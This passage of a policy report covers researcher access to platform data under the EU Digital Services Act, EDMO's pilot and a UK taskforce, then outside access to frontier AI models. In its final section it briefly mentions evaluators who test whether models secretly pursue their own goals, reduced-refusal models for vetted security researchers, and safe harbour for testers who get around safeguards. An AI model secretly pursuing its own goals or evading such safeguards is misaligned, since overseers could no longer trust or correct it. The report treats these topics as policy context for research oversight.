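- which security duties belonged to the researchers and which to CASD;
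- what each party would have to do if the data leaked;
- what duties the researchers would have if their analysis produced specially protected information about someone.

At least one researcher was not comfortable signing, so the team never gained access to TikTok's data. Logistical problems between CASD and the Amsterdam researchers had also slowed the work.

TikTok's caution about liability is understandable, and the last point is a real legal difficulty, because a pattern of complaints about, say, religious posts might suggest what a user believes. But Meta faced similar risks with its links data and was satisfied with CASD's ordinary agreements. This suggests that a company can choose to rely on the host's contract, and that each university then avoids a negotiation it may not have the lawyers for.

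### Ninety days with incomplete data

Meta at first offered only 30 days of access and said that its settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required the limit. EDMO's representatives knew that the FTC had publicly warned Meta not to use the settlement as an excuse to obstruct good-faith research, and they objected. Meta then acknowledged that the settlement did not require the 30-day limit and extended access to 90 days. TikTok had agreed to 365 days of access to its data, though nobody got to use it.

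The exchange over the 30 days is one of the pilot's more useful results. A single academic might easily have accepted Meta's legal argument, but EDMO had people who knew the FTC's position and had enough standing to press the point.

Ninety days was still too short for the researchers to finish checking whether the data were complete and accurate, which they had planned to concentrate on. The checks they completed suggested that some data were probably missing, and none of the participants had considered what to do if that proved true.

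The cause of the apparent gaps remains unknown. EDMO called both companies eager and productive partners but found that many of the staff who built the datasets did not understand research well enough to notice when their decisions might damage it. The omission of half of US users from the earlier links data shows how harmful such an unnoticed decision can be. According to Ginsborg, participants at the May 2024 workshop had already concluded that researchers could not be expected to test the quality of platforms' data individually and that an independent organisation should do it.

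### The "chicken and egg" problem

A researcher's application must describe the project's risks and propose safeguards. But the risks depend on details of the data that she may not learn until the company responds. The participants called this the "chicken and egg dilemma", and EDMO illustrates it with a request for users' ages.

A platform usually has both the age that users enter, which is often missing or false, and an estimate that its software makes from their behaviour, which tends to be much more accurate. Suppose a researcher asks for the estimates, broken down by year of birth. Exact years make individuals easier to recognise, and few users know that such estimates exist, so she proposes strict safeguards and agrees to work in a secure processing environment, even though it restricts the analyses she can run.

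The company then replies that its estimates are much cruder than she assumed, with only broad groups such as 18 to 34 and 35 to 50. If she accepts the cruder data, the risk falls and she may no longer need the secure environment, but the reviewers have approved a plan written for different data. The approved safeguards can also be too weak, if data that sounded harmless turns out to reveal people's health or politics, or to cover so few people that someone could identify them.

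The pilot's researchers were unusually well placed because they had codebooks and knew they would be working at CASD. Even those codebooks had needed several rounds of questions before they were detailed enough. The researchers still could not complete a standard privacy assessment when they applied. The companies had not yet built the datasets, so nobody knew how many records or users they would contain. The researchers also did not know the terms on which CASD would store and delete the data. They could not guarantee that users could exercise their privacy rights, because only the platforms could help them do so.

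EDMO recommended that coordinators approve researchers on the best information available and let them tighten or relax their safeguards later. It also welcomed a provision in the draft rules for companies to publish inventories of their data, and suggested the documentation of Twitter's former research API as a model. These proposals are sensible, but someone would have to check the revised safeguards, and experts and regulators were already short of time in the pilot.

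### Did the mock body make vetting faster?

One of EDMO's four main conclusions was that an independent intermediary "can help significantly streamline vetting processes". The head of the mock body invited 15 experts from around the world. Fewer than half were available, but the pilot needed only a handful, and those who took part delivered their reviews on time.

The reviewers found the task confusing. The data plan was very different from the journal articles they were used to judging, and some expected long sections on method that the DSA does not require. Several struggled to apply the standards despite extensive written guidance. The head of the mock body answered their questions and sometimes corrected them. EDMO accepted that nobody could do this for a large number of applications. It wanted a permanent body to train its reviewers and already planned to pay them.

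Recruiting reviewers could become a serious burden. If each application needed three reviewers and just under half of the people invited agreed, a body handling 100 applications a year would need to send more than 600 invitations. Payment might persuade more people to agree, but the pilot did not test that.

There is little evidence that the mock body saved time. It handled only two applications, and EDMO did not report how many days the reviews took or compare them with reviews that a regulator had done without help. An intermediary saves a regulator work only if the regulator relies on its advice, but in the pilot one of the two national coordinators still carried out a thorough review, and the Irish regulator then started another. It is more plausible that a body with contacts in many countries can find suitable experts more easily than a national regulator can.

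The worst failures came after vetting. Both applications passed expert review and won national approval, but then ran into trouble over contracts, time limits and missing data. EDMO wrote that the most significant obstacles arose in supplying the data. EDMO's 2023 plan gave the permanent body several functions relevant to these problems, but the mock body was only meant to review proposals and advise regulators. EDMO's staff and the researchers did some of the remaining work.

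| Task planned for the permanent body | Who did it in the pilot | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing proposals and advising regulators | The mock body, alongside the regulators | Two favourable letters and two national approvals |
| Reviewing codebooks | EDMO's staff and the researchers | Usable codebooks after several rounds of comments |
| Auditing the data | Nobody; the researchers tried to check Meta's data after receiving them | Signs of missing data, but no firm answer |
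| Settling disputes | EDMO's staff, informally | 90 days of access to Meta's data instead of 30, but no sight of Meta's contract and no agreement that every researcher would sign with TikTok |

The pilot therefore provides stronger support for the tasks that the mock body did not perform than for the one it did. It also suggests that mediation has limits, since EDMO persuaded Meta to accept a longer period but could not make it reveal a contract. A binding order from a regulator might have made Meta reveal it, because both companies took part voluntarily. The pilot did not include even a mock order, so it could not show how much difference one would make.

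EDMO therefore asked the European Commission to change the draft rules so that researchers could request mediation before and after receiving data, which would help those who discover gaps in the data. The draft prohibited companies from setting storage or deletion terms that hinder approved research, and EDMO also asked for this ban to apply explicitly to data held by a host such as CASD.

### Sixty days instead of twenty-one

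The draft rules gave the coordinator in the company's home country 21 days to decide on a complete application. EDMO thought this was unrealistic even under the best conditions and, after consulting researchers, recommended 60 days. Its Irish branch, EDMO Ireland, asked only for flexibility in the 21-day limit while the system was new.

The pilot supports EDMO's view that 21 days is too short for a regulator that has to find outside experts, explain an unfamiliar task to them and then weigh their advice. It gives less support to the 60-day figure, which EDMO did not derive from measured review times. Trained reviewers might work faster than the pilot's newcomers did. But the pilot's applicants came from well-resourced universities with their own lawyers and data protection officers, and they dealt with unusually cooperative companies. Many later applicants will lack these advantages, so their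 applications may need more work. The recommended limit also covers only the decision on the researcher, so it would not have prevented the long negotiation with TikTok.

Tromble told the 2024 workshop that the biggest potential hurdle was a flood of requests that would overwhelm the regulators. A longer deadline gives a regulator more time for each application but no more staff. The Commission's final rules took effect in October 2025, according to the European Board for Digital Services' *Researchers’ access to platforms’ data* (2025).

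### EDMO evaluates its own proposal

EDMO wrote the draft code, proposed the intermediary body, negotiated the datasets, prepared the application forms and paid the researchers. It then wrote the evaluation and submitted it to the Commission as feedback on the draft rules. According to EDMO's list of members, the group that designed the body included staff of Meta, TikTok, CASD, Institut Mines-Télécom and the University of Amsterdam. All five took part in the pilot. Claes de Vreese of Amsterdam, another member of that group, signed the evaluation with Tromble. The pilot had no outside observer like Michael Wagner, who had followed Meta's 2020 election study.

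This is a reason to discount EDMO's claim about streamlining, which its evidence does not fully support. EDMO's account of the failures is more credible, because it had little to gain by reporting that its model agreement had not satisfied everyone or that it had no plan for incomplete data.

The companies have published little that could be used to check EDMO's account. TikTok promised further details "once available". EDMO's *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025) found that neither company had disclosed the pilot's outcomes. It rated Meta's compliance with its promises on sensitive data as "low" and TikTok's as "partial", even though only Meta's data had reached the researchers. The ratings largely reflect how well each company documented its arrangements, so they are a poor guide to which company shared data.

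In its March 2025 report, Meta states that the EDMO process "has not yet vetted research proposals" and lists zero projects for every country. Taken literally, this contradicts EDMO's account of two favourable reviews. Meta was probably counting only projects approved by the permanent body, which did not exist.

### More work for CASD

Meta continued to use CASD after the pilot. CASD had hosted a single project for EDMO, and it describes a larger trial with Instagram data, for up to seven projects, as the next step. The Center for Open Science, a US non-profit that promotes transparent research, runs that trial with Meta. Meta's *Other research tools and data catalogue* says that the Instagram users in each study consent to the use of their data, and that Meta does not select the researchers or contribute to their questions.

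CASD's role changed more when it later began vetting applications to the Meta Content Library, because in the pilot it had only hosted data and acted on another body's letter. CASD's *New project with Meta* gives the aims as faster processing and independent assessment. CASD now does for Meta's public data some of what EDMO wanted its permanent intermediary to do for many platforms, but under an arrangement with one of the companies that researchers want to study.

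## Regulators and public bodies as intermediaries in the EU and the UK

Meta and TikTok took part in EDMO's pilot voluntarily, and the Irish regulator never issued even a mock order for their data. Digital Services Coordinators have been able to issue real orders since 29 October 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure for giving vetted researchers access to non-public data. The UK has no such procedure yet, but Parliament has given the government the power to create one, and a taskforce published proposals for it in September 2026.

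### Which jobs the EU rules assign

The regulation makes the coordinators responsible for choosing researchers and for most of the review, but it leaves an intermediary's other tasks to anyone willing to do them.

| Job | Who does it under the EU rules | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing researchers | The coordinator in the platform's home country, sometimes after a first check by the researcher's own national coordinator | Very little |
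| Reviewing proposals | The same coordinator, which checks that the data are necessary and the safeguards adequate | Whether anyone reviews ethics or scientific quality |
| Hosting data | The platform, an outside host or the researcher's institution, as the coordinator decides | Who sets up and funds an outside host |
| Checking data | Nobody, though the platform must supply codebooks and records of changes | Whether the data are complete and accurate |
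| Settling disputes | The coordinator, with optional mediation and the courts | How a researcher can challenge poor data |
| Paying | The platform, for mediation only | Who pays for the research, the expert advice and the hosting |

The most worrying gap is that nobody is responsible for checking the data. Half of Facebook's US users were missing from the links data for about two years, and the pilot's researchers ran out of time to test what Meta had given them. Under the regulation, a platform must tell the coordinator within three working days that it has given researchers access, but nobody has to examine what it supplied. Researchers have to notice missing data themselves, though they can then report it to an authority with legal powers, which Social Science One's grantees could not do.

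### From the portal to a reasoned request

A political scientist in Paris who wants to know which Facebook users saw false stories before an election, and how they behaved afterwards, can now ask for the table that Social Science One never obtained. The regulation's preamble lists "individual-level content exposure and engagement histories" among the data that researchers may request, along with the results of tests on new features and records of changes to moderation systems. Readers of the 2020 election study might have learned of Meta's 63 emergency changes from such a record.

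Platforms may still resist such requests. In *Regulating a floating signifier*, Annabell (2026) points out that neither the DSA nor the regulation defines "data", and argues that companies take it to mean aggregated, anonymised figures in datasets they have already prepared. The preamble's examples contradict that reading, but a preamble only guides how courts and regulators interpret the binding articles.

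She begins with Meta's data catalogue. Every platform covered by the rules must publish one and suggest how researchers might access each kind of data. The catalogue does not have to be complete, and she may ask for data it leaves out. Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, told a conference in September 2026 that the catalogues were still highly superficial, according to Bruns. Applicants therefore face much the same problem as researchers in the pilot, who had to propose safeguards before they knew what the data would look like.

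The researcher applies through an online portal run by the Commission. She has to show that she belongs to a research organisation, declare that she has no relevant commercial interests, disclose her funding and promise to publish her results free of charge. She also explains why she needs the data, what risks they pose and how she will protect them. If the data are available elsewhere, she must justify asking for them again, for example by showing that the other source is unreliable. Bekavac and Mayer's finding that many public posts are missing from Meta's library could help her show this.

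Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, makes the decision because Facebook has its European base in Ireland. She can apply to it directly or go through the French coordinator, which makes an initial assessment and forwards the application to Dublin. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* encourages researchers in the EU to use their national coordinator because the regulator expects so many applications. To compare Facebook with TikTok, she would need a separate application for each platform.

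The Irish regulator has 80 working days, or about 16 weeks, to issue a reasoned request or explain why it cannot. The draft had allowed 21 days for a complete application, and EDMO had recommended 60. The final limit means a longer wait for researchers but is more realistic, and it runs from the day they submit the application. The regulator may take longer if it gives reasons and a new date, for instance when it needs to check a data transfer outside Europe. The regulation sets no maximum for these extensions.

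A reasoned request specifies when access begins and ends and how the platform must provide the data. The coordinator publishes a summary of each request on the portal. Over time, these summaries should help applicants who cannot learn much from the catalogues.

### When the platform objects

A platform that receives a reasoned request can ask the coordinator to amend it on two grounds: that it does not have the data, or that sharing them would create a significant vulnerability in the security of its service or in the protection of confidential information, such as trade secrets. The coordinator checks whether the platform has substantiated its claim and whether stricter access conditions would solve the problem. According to the preamble, commercial considerations may justify such conditions but should not lead to an automatic refusal. Facebook's agreement with Social Science One gave the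 company much more freedom, allowing it to intervene to protect its "competitive standing".

If the platform disagrees with the coordinator's decision, it can request mediation at its own expense. The coordinator may decline, and still makes the final decision if mediation fails. Researchers cannot start mediation, although the coordinator may invite them to join. EDMO had asked for researchers to have the right to start it, but the Commission did not include this.

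The DSA sets the two 15-day limits below, and the regulation sets the others.

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Coordinator decides on the application | 80 working days, with extensions possible |
| Platform asks for an amendment | 15 days |
| Coordinator decides on the amendment | 15 days |
| Platform requests mediation | 5 working days |
| The two sides choose a mediator and begin | 20 working days |
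| Mediation | Up to 40 working days |

If everyone took the full time allowed, a contested application would take about 33 weeks, before any extension or court case. Mediation does not prevent either side from going to court. The law firm Matheson says in *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* that a platform which believes a researcher is entitled to no data may have to appeal under Irish broadcasting law, within a tight time limit.

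### Outside experts and outside hosts

Article 14 of the regulation provides that a coordinator "may decide to consult experts" before it issues a reasoned request or rules on an amendment. The experts must declare that they have no ties to the platform or the applicants and no interest in the outcome. The coordinator then records their opinion in an information system that the EU's regulators share.

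The Commission could have created a standing body like the one EDMO had proposed. Its explanatory memorandum (European Commission, 2025) notes that the DSA allows for "independent advisory mechanisms" where necessary, which is broad enough to cover such a body. Under the final rules, each coordinator has to find its own experts, and the regulation has no provision for paying them. Several coordinators could use the same outside organisation to recruit reviewers, as the pilot's mock body did, but somebody would have to set it up and fund it.

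According to the preamble, when a coordinator chooses a secure processing environment, either the platform or "a third party provider" may run it, so a centre such as CASD could hold a platform's data. Whoever runs the environment, the coordinator must obtain documents showing that the operator gives researchers individual logins, limits them to the approved data and keeps records of what they do. The operator must also provide enough computing power for the project, since a secure system can still be too slow to use.

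The rules forbid platforms from imposing storage or deletion terms, or limits on standard analytical tools, that could hinder the research, unless the reasoned request mentions them. EDMO wanted this ban to cover outside hosts explicitly, but the final text names only platforms. A coordinator could probably prevent a host from imposing such restrictions by asking to see its terms before approving it, but the regulation does not require coordinators to ask for the host's contract with the platform.

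### Forty-nine applications and no approvals

On 19 May 2026 the Commission and a group of coordinators met the platforms to prepare for the first requests. By then the coordinators had received 49 applications, which they were still assessing, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most sought data from social media companies, on subjects such as illegal content, advertising and AI features. The platforms described their work on catalogues and said they were willing to cooperate, though they had not yet received a request.

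Four months later, Weller told her audience that the coordinators had not approved any applications for non-public data. By then, even an application submitted on the day of the roundtable had passed the normal 80-day limit, so each of the 49 must have failed, been withdrawn or run past that limit. In mid-2026, Matheson was also still expecting the first Irish reasoned request.

Weller's account suggests that the delay comes from the work each application involves. The number of applications does not explain it very well, since there were 49 in less than seven months, far fewer than Rebekah Tromble, the pilot's chair, had feared. Coordinators examine applications closely and go through several rounds of questions before considering approval. Applicants need a data management plan and a data protection assessment, and have to follow an international security standard. EDMO's first working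 group had decided against requiring such a standard, partly because of the cost.

Ireland's regulator does most of this work, and it has been hiring while learning the job. Coimisiún na Meán's *Assistant Director, Vetted Researchers, 18 month fixed-term contract* (2025), a recruitment notice from December, reports that the regulator grew from 40 people to 200 in its first two years and wanted more than 300. The regulator advertised this post after the rules had taken effect and offered it for 18 months, but an intermediary that depends on experienced reviewers needs to keep them for longer than that.

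Coordinators have good reason to be careful with the first orders, since a platform may challenge them in court and later applicants will copy successful applications. A slow first year therefore does not prove that the system will fail. But researchers who study an election or a new feature need data while the question still matters, and the binding procedure had given them none by September 2026, whereas Meta's voluntary arrangement in the pilot had provided 90 days of access.

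### X as its own gatekeeper

Under the DSA, the platform makes the first decision on a request for public data, and Coimisiún na Meán cannot make the request on a researcher's behalf. Researchers must also consider whether public data would be enough before they apply for more sensitive data.

The case of X showed the weakness of letting a company with a legal duty to give researchers access also control how they apply. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million in its first non-compliance decision under the DSA. The fine covered X's paid verification badges, its advertising archive and its treatment of researchers. X's terms prohibited researchers from collecting public posts automatically, and its application process put unnecessary obstacles in their way.

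The Commission had opened its case two years earlier. A fine can persuade X and other companies to treat later applicants better, but it does not give earlier applicants the data when they needed it. An intermediary that decides on each application can correct an unreasonable refusal much sooner, if it works faster than the coordinators did in their first year.

### What ChatGPT's designation opens to researchers

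The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (IP/26/1772). PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports that the decision was based on user numbers declared by the company, which were more than three times the legal threshold. ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot the Commission had designated, according to Hajdari's *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). OpenAI has until the end of December 2026 to comply.

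Researchers will then be able to apply for data that help them study risks to EU society. They might ask for records of what ChatGPT told users about how to vote, or for the results of tests that OpenAI ran before it introduced a feature for teenagers. They could also ask for records of changes to the company's moderation systems to find out why the answers to some questions became more cautious. These data would be valuable because outsiders can send their own questions to ChatGPT but cannot see what millions of other people ask it.

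The designation does not give researchers training access. The rules require a company to share data it holds, but fine-tuning would require OpenAI to let an outsider produce a new version of its model. A researcher might argue that a model's weights are data, since neither the DSA nor the regulation defines the word. That argument is not absurd, but it stretches the rules, whose examples of data are mostly records of what users saw and did and of how a service treated them. OpenAI could reply that sharing the weights would expose a trade secret, and the coordinator would have to decide whether a secure environment was enough protection.

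### The UK taskforce's three routes

In the UK, the Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom demand information from companies to supervise them. Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands* reports that a court rejected the three companies' challenge to demands for data on content moderation because the companies had not shown that the burden was disproportionate. Outside researchers do not have this power and still depend on what companies choose to provide.

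The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows the government to change that for research into online safety. Ofcom had considered three kinds of independent intermediary, which differ mainly in who holds the data:

- **Direct access:** companies keep the data, and the intermediary gives accredited researchers a secure way to reach them.
- **Notice to service:** a researcher asks the intermediary for particular data, and the company must supply them if the intermediary approves. This is the closest to the EU procedure.
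- **Repository:** the intermediary provides access itself and may store the data.

Smart Data Research UK, a publicly funded programme, set up the Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce in 2025 to advise on next steps. Its chairs were Amy Orben of Cambridge, who studies technology and adolescent mental health, and Katharine Dommett of Sheffield, who studies digital campaigning. According to Smart Data Research UK's *Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce*, the taskforce had no enforcement power.

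*Social Media Data Access to Reduce Online Harms* (2026), the interim report of the Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce, gives an example from Born in Bradford, a long-running health study. The study asks children how long they spend online each day, but their answers don't show what they see there. Researchers could learn much more if young people could easily donate their own records, but platforms decide how easy that is. The example is good, but two of the report's three case studies come from the taskforce's own chairs, who would benefit from better access.

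The final report, published on 9 September 2026, recommends three routes, according to Gardener (2026) in *Final report*. The first is scraping, the automated collection of public posts, for which researchers need clearer legal guidance. Boutopoulou, the report's lead author, adds that a statutory safe harbour could later give them more lasting protection. Researchers would otherwise risk being sued by a platform, and larger universities can bear that risk more easily than charities. The report therefore also proposes a legal defence fund.

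The second route is data donation, in which people give researchers their own records. In principle it needs no platform approval, but volunteers may differ from other users, and they can supply only what the platform lets them download.

The most significant proposal is an independent statutory intermediary that would help accredit researchers, govern the data and arrange secure access. It would cover data that researchers cannot get by scraping or data donation. The taskforce wants the government to settle the legal and governance foundations first, learn from existing data centres and involve researchers in the design. Its members have not yet decided how to fund the body or how it would work with platforms.

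The interim report had also called for a secure repository for "the most socially urgent platform data". Smart Data Research UK's *Written evidence to the House of Commons Science Innovation and Technology Committee* (2026) explains that the repository would hold sensitive data that researchers could not otherwise get. Because the host would have its own copy of the data, as Michigan does with the 2020 election data, a company could not cut off researchers simply by closing a tool. But someone would have to decide what to collect before researchers know what they will need. The taskforce partly dealt with this by also recommending a legal procedure, modelled on the DSA, for requesting particular data.

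Judging by their public statements, neither the government nor Ofcom has formally answered the final report. In June the taskforce complained that the responsible department kept calling researcher access a priority but had published no plan for carrying out Ofcom's recommendations, almost a year after they appeared. In September, Boutopoulou still described the government's consultation as forthcoming. The UK can therefore learn from the EU's first year if it eventually sets up a system for researcher access.

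### The case for a regulator

A regulator can compel a company to share data. Under the Law Reform Commission's updated text of Ireland's *Broadcasting Act 2009*, a platform "shall provide access" to a vetted researcher once the Irish regulator has issued a reasoned request. Earlier intermediaries lacked this power. Social Science One could only complain publicly when Facebook missed its deadlines, and the companies were free to abandon their promise to fund EDMO's body. A company also cannot replace a regulator the way Meta replaced the University of Michigan as reviewer for its Content Library.

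The EU has divided this power between national coordinators, who issue the orders, and the Commission, which is ultimately responsible for enforcing them against the largest platforms. If Meta ignored an Irish order, the researcher might have to wait for the Commission to act. The X case took two years, so the threat of a fine will work best on companies that want to avoid a long dispute. A company willing to fight may gain more from the delay than it loses to the fine.

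### Objections to a regulator, and some replies

The Irish experience gives critics a strong argument that a regulator handling complaints, investigations and child safety may lack the capacity to judge statistical methods too. The regulator's supporters can reasonably reply that this is a staffing problem and that it can pay for outside advice, but the regulation makes expert advice optional and provides no money for it. A specialist body could review proposals while the regulator kept the power to issue orders. The pilot tried a version of this, with mixed results.

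Political pressure on regulators is harder to fix with a larger budget. Governments may want to protect companies that bring jobs, and US officials have attacked the DSA as a burden on American business. Peers notes that nearly half of the companies covered by the DSA's strictest rules are not American, which weakens the claim that the law singles out American companies. Companies can also apply pressure through the courts. Irish Legal News' *High Court* reports that a challenge by Elon Musk and X put one of the Irish regulator's DSA investigations on hold until the challenge failed and the court lifted the stay.

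Pressure can also come from the regulator itself. The regulation describes researchers' findings as valuable input for enforcing the DSA, so a company may see a vetted researcher as an unpaid investigator and have a reason to contest even harmless requests. A regulator might also favour projects that support its current cases. The published summaries offer some protection because they show outsiders which projects led to orders, but they do not cover the applications that the regulator rejected. The UK taskforce's independent body would separate research from enforcement more clearly, though that would depend on who appointed its leaders and who funded it.

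The last objection is that the law limits what researchers can use the data to study. EU researchers can use the procedure only to study risks to EU society or the measures taken against them, and the UK's power covers only online safety. Supporters can point out that the EU defines these risks broadly, to include elections, discrimination, fundamental rights and harm to children. Most research that embarrasses a platform would probably qualify. A linguist who wants private messages to study how slang spreads probably would not, and neither would an economist studying how small firms set their advertising budgets. They still have to persuade the company to share its data.

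## Who decides on outside access to frontier AI models

Researchers who want more than ordinary use of a closed AI model usually have to persuade the company to allow it. In late 2026, the three main ways to get access are to apply to a programme the company runs, work for one of the few organisations it has chosen to evaluate its models, or join a government testing body.

### Company programmes, chosen evaluators and government testers

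*External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) examined what six developers offered researchers in August 2024. OpenAI gave selected researchers credit to spend on its models, listed the topics that interested it most, and did not reply to applicants it turned down. Anthropic offered $1,000 of credit for safety research. Recipients had to follow the same usage rules as other customers and could not fine-tune the models. Google had no such programme. These schemes mostly made ordinary use cheaper. Many developers also sold customers some fine-tuning, but researchers often could not get the "base" model, the version before the company trains it how to behave.

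Some newer programmes offer security researchers more access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, describes OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which launched in February 2026. The programme vets security researchers and gives them versions of OpenAI's models that refuse fewer requests. Anthropic runs a similar scheme, according to a comment under *Model access for third-parties*, a 2026 post on a forum for AI safety researchers. The commenter knew of no equivalent for people who study how AI might speed up AI research.

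Companies give deeper access to a handful of evaluators under contract. METR, a non-profit, measures what AI models can do and assesses the risks, while Apollo Research tests whether models secretly pursue goals of their own. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot that the non-profit ran early in 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally.

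Outsiders often cannot find out what access an evaluator has. In the forum discussion, someone from METR wrote that it had not publicly disclosed its levels of access, except for models whose evaluations it had published. One of those was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR had tested before release in a version without the usual safeguards. Another commenter wrote that Apollo did not have access to a version of Anthropic's Fable model without the filters that restrict AI research. Some participants defended secrecy because an evaluator with special access might attract hackers, or prompt other organisations to pester the company for the same terms. Others thought it clearly bad if evaluators had given up the right to complain in public. The second group has the better argument, since readers cannot judge a result without knowing which version of the model the evaluator tested.

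Anthropic went further on 15 October 2026, when it announced that it had begun giving six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and a workspace. A Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, covers the announcement and adds that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis.

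Governments also test models themselves. According to Hurel and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested models before release under voluntary agreements, and in 2025 the government refocused it on national security. Both bodies depend heavily on companies' cooperation. In 2024, Harrington and Vermeulen reported that the British institute could not get models before release, although companies had promised to provide them.

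| Route | Who selects | What outsiders get | Fine-tuning of the strongest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company programme | The company | Credit for ordinary use; for vetted security researchers, models that refuse less | Anthropic's programme excluded it in 2024; no sign that others now include it |
| Contract with an evaluator | The company, which negotiates terms with each evaluator | Models before release, sometimes without safeguards; confidential documents; for six METR staff, internal tools | Unclear |
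| Government testing | The government picks the testers, and the company agrees to take part | Models before and after release | Unclear |

The EU has tried to make evaluators' access less dependent on companies' goodwill. Companies that sign its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice promise independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including, where appropriate, access to a model's internal components and to versions without safeguards. But the code does not define "sufficient", and it is written for evaluations of a company's models, so it may be of little help to academics with their own research questions.

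### Five proposals

Researchers have proposed alternatives since 2023. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) draws on a review of published papers and interviews with AI researchers to identify what access different kinds of work require. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes protections for people who look for faults in released models. Harrington and Vermeulen, who both worked at AWO, applied lessons from social media. Vermeulen had led the drafting of EDMO's code there.

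The two proposals from 2026 have different aims. Hurel and colleagues want to make access secure enough for companies to grant it. The forum post calls for "model access parity", meaning safety researchers outside a company should be able to use models as good as those its staff use.

| Proposal | Who would stand in the middle | Powers | Training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bucknall and Trager, 2023 | A board independent of the company's own research, or a separate organisation | The board could decide on each project; the organisation could also enforce security rules and host joint research | Yes, for sufficiently trusted researchers |
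| Longpre and colleagues, 2024 | Universities, non-profits or a public computing programme | Approve researchers and help to review appeals | Not among the promises they ask companies to make |
| Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024 | An existing public body, an industry-funded one, or a regulator with expert advisers | Vet researchers, allocate subsidised use and authorise deeper access; binding only with a law behind it | Yes, through a special research service |
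| Hurel and colleagues, 2026 | No new body; existing forums of companies, evaluators and experts | Agree on common terms and security practices | Yes, as one kind of access that a company may grant |
| *Model access for third-parties*, 2026 | No particular body | None | Discussed, but ranked as the least urgent problem |

### What researchers need from a model

Bucknall and Trager divided access into five kinds: asking a model questions, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internal workings, changing those workings directly, and having background information such as the training data. They found that much testing of models' abilities required only asking questions, though some evaluators also wanted fine-tuning to bring out abilities a model did not otherwise show. Research on alignment, which aims to make models do what people intend, relied heavily on fine-tuning. The alignment papers in their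 sample all used private models or models with published weights, and none used a company's API.

Fine-tuning takes several forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the simplest, a researcher supplies examples of the answers she wants. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and she supplies a way of scoring them. She might also want to change the mathematical rule that determines what training penalises, or freeze part of the model so that training doesn't change it. Bucknall and Trager recommended that companies build "research APIs" that offer at least supervised fine-tuning. They also asked for stable versions, so that a model does not change or disappear during a study, and for families of related models that researchers can compare.

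Researchers have reported dropping projects because they couldn't get a suitable model. One wanted to study how a model keeps track of words that stand for other things, as *x* and *y* do in algebra, but the best models with published weights were not good enough at it. That example is dated because today's open models are far more capable, but the problem remains for anyone studying an ability or a danger that appears first in the strongest closed models.

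The forum post focuses more on researchers who use AI to do their work. When it was written, the most powerful internal models were not for sale, and its author estimated that public models would lag three to six months behind them. Such a delay matters more as progress speeds up. In one of the post's forecasts, for February 2029, the best model makes software research 84 times faster, while the best model from three months earlier makes it only nine times faster. An outsider with the older model would then work at about a ninth of the speed of the company's staff. These numbers come from a single forecasting model, and the author expects them to overstate the gap for most outsiders. The author also thought it plausible that companies would soon stop selling their best models widely. Companies have released stronger models since, so this has not happened so far.

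The post ranks fine-tuning last among the causes of a gap, arguing that companies will already have trained their models well for their own work and that those skills should carry over to what outsiders do. One reply objects that this applies to people who use a model as an assistant, and that people who study models have a much greater need for fine-tuning and access to the models' internals. The distinction is convincing because a faster assistant cannot show whether another model has lost a dangerous ability or only learned to refuse.

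In the same reply, the commenter is fairly optimistic that companies will build safer fine-tuning services, because as their models become more valuable, they will want systems that remain secure even if an employee is a spy. Such systems would also make it easier to admit outsiders. If there were, say, a fifth as many outsiders as employees with access, the added risk could be small. The commenter accepts that these services might still leak some of a company's secrets.

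### Who would review researchers

Longpre and colleagues wrote their proposal after OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research. Companies' terms prohibited much of what testers have to do, such as trying to get around a model's safeguards. Longpre and colleagues asked companies to promise not to sue researchers who acted in good faith and reported faults responsibly. They also asked companies to promise to try not to penalise these researchers' accounts, and to offer independent review of research proposals and a transparent appeals process.

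A company cannot easily tell a researcher from a criminal when both ask a model for something harmful. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggested that outside organisations vet researchers in advance. A university would approve people in its network and give them access through an API key, a code that identifies the organisation to the company. If someone misused the model, the company could trace the misuse to the university, which would be responsible for it. Companies would not have to review applications, but a cautious university might be reluctant to approve riskier projects.

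Longpre and colleagues cited the University of Michigan, which then vetted researchers for Meta, as a working example. Meta has since given that job to another organisation, which illustrates a weakness in the proposal. Longpre and colleagues recognised part of the danger, warning that companies might pick only a few partners or exclude critical ones. They wanted the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a US public programme that provides researchers with computing power and models, to help choose the partners.

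NAIRR's pilot suggests that a public intermediary may not be enough. Researchers applied through the US National Science Foundation, but Anthropic had already ruled out the studies most likely to embarrass it. The company provided its models to ten researchers, but only for projects related to climate change. According to Harrington and Vermeulen, evaluations of Claude and research on Claude were out of scope.

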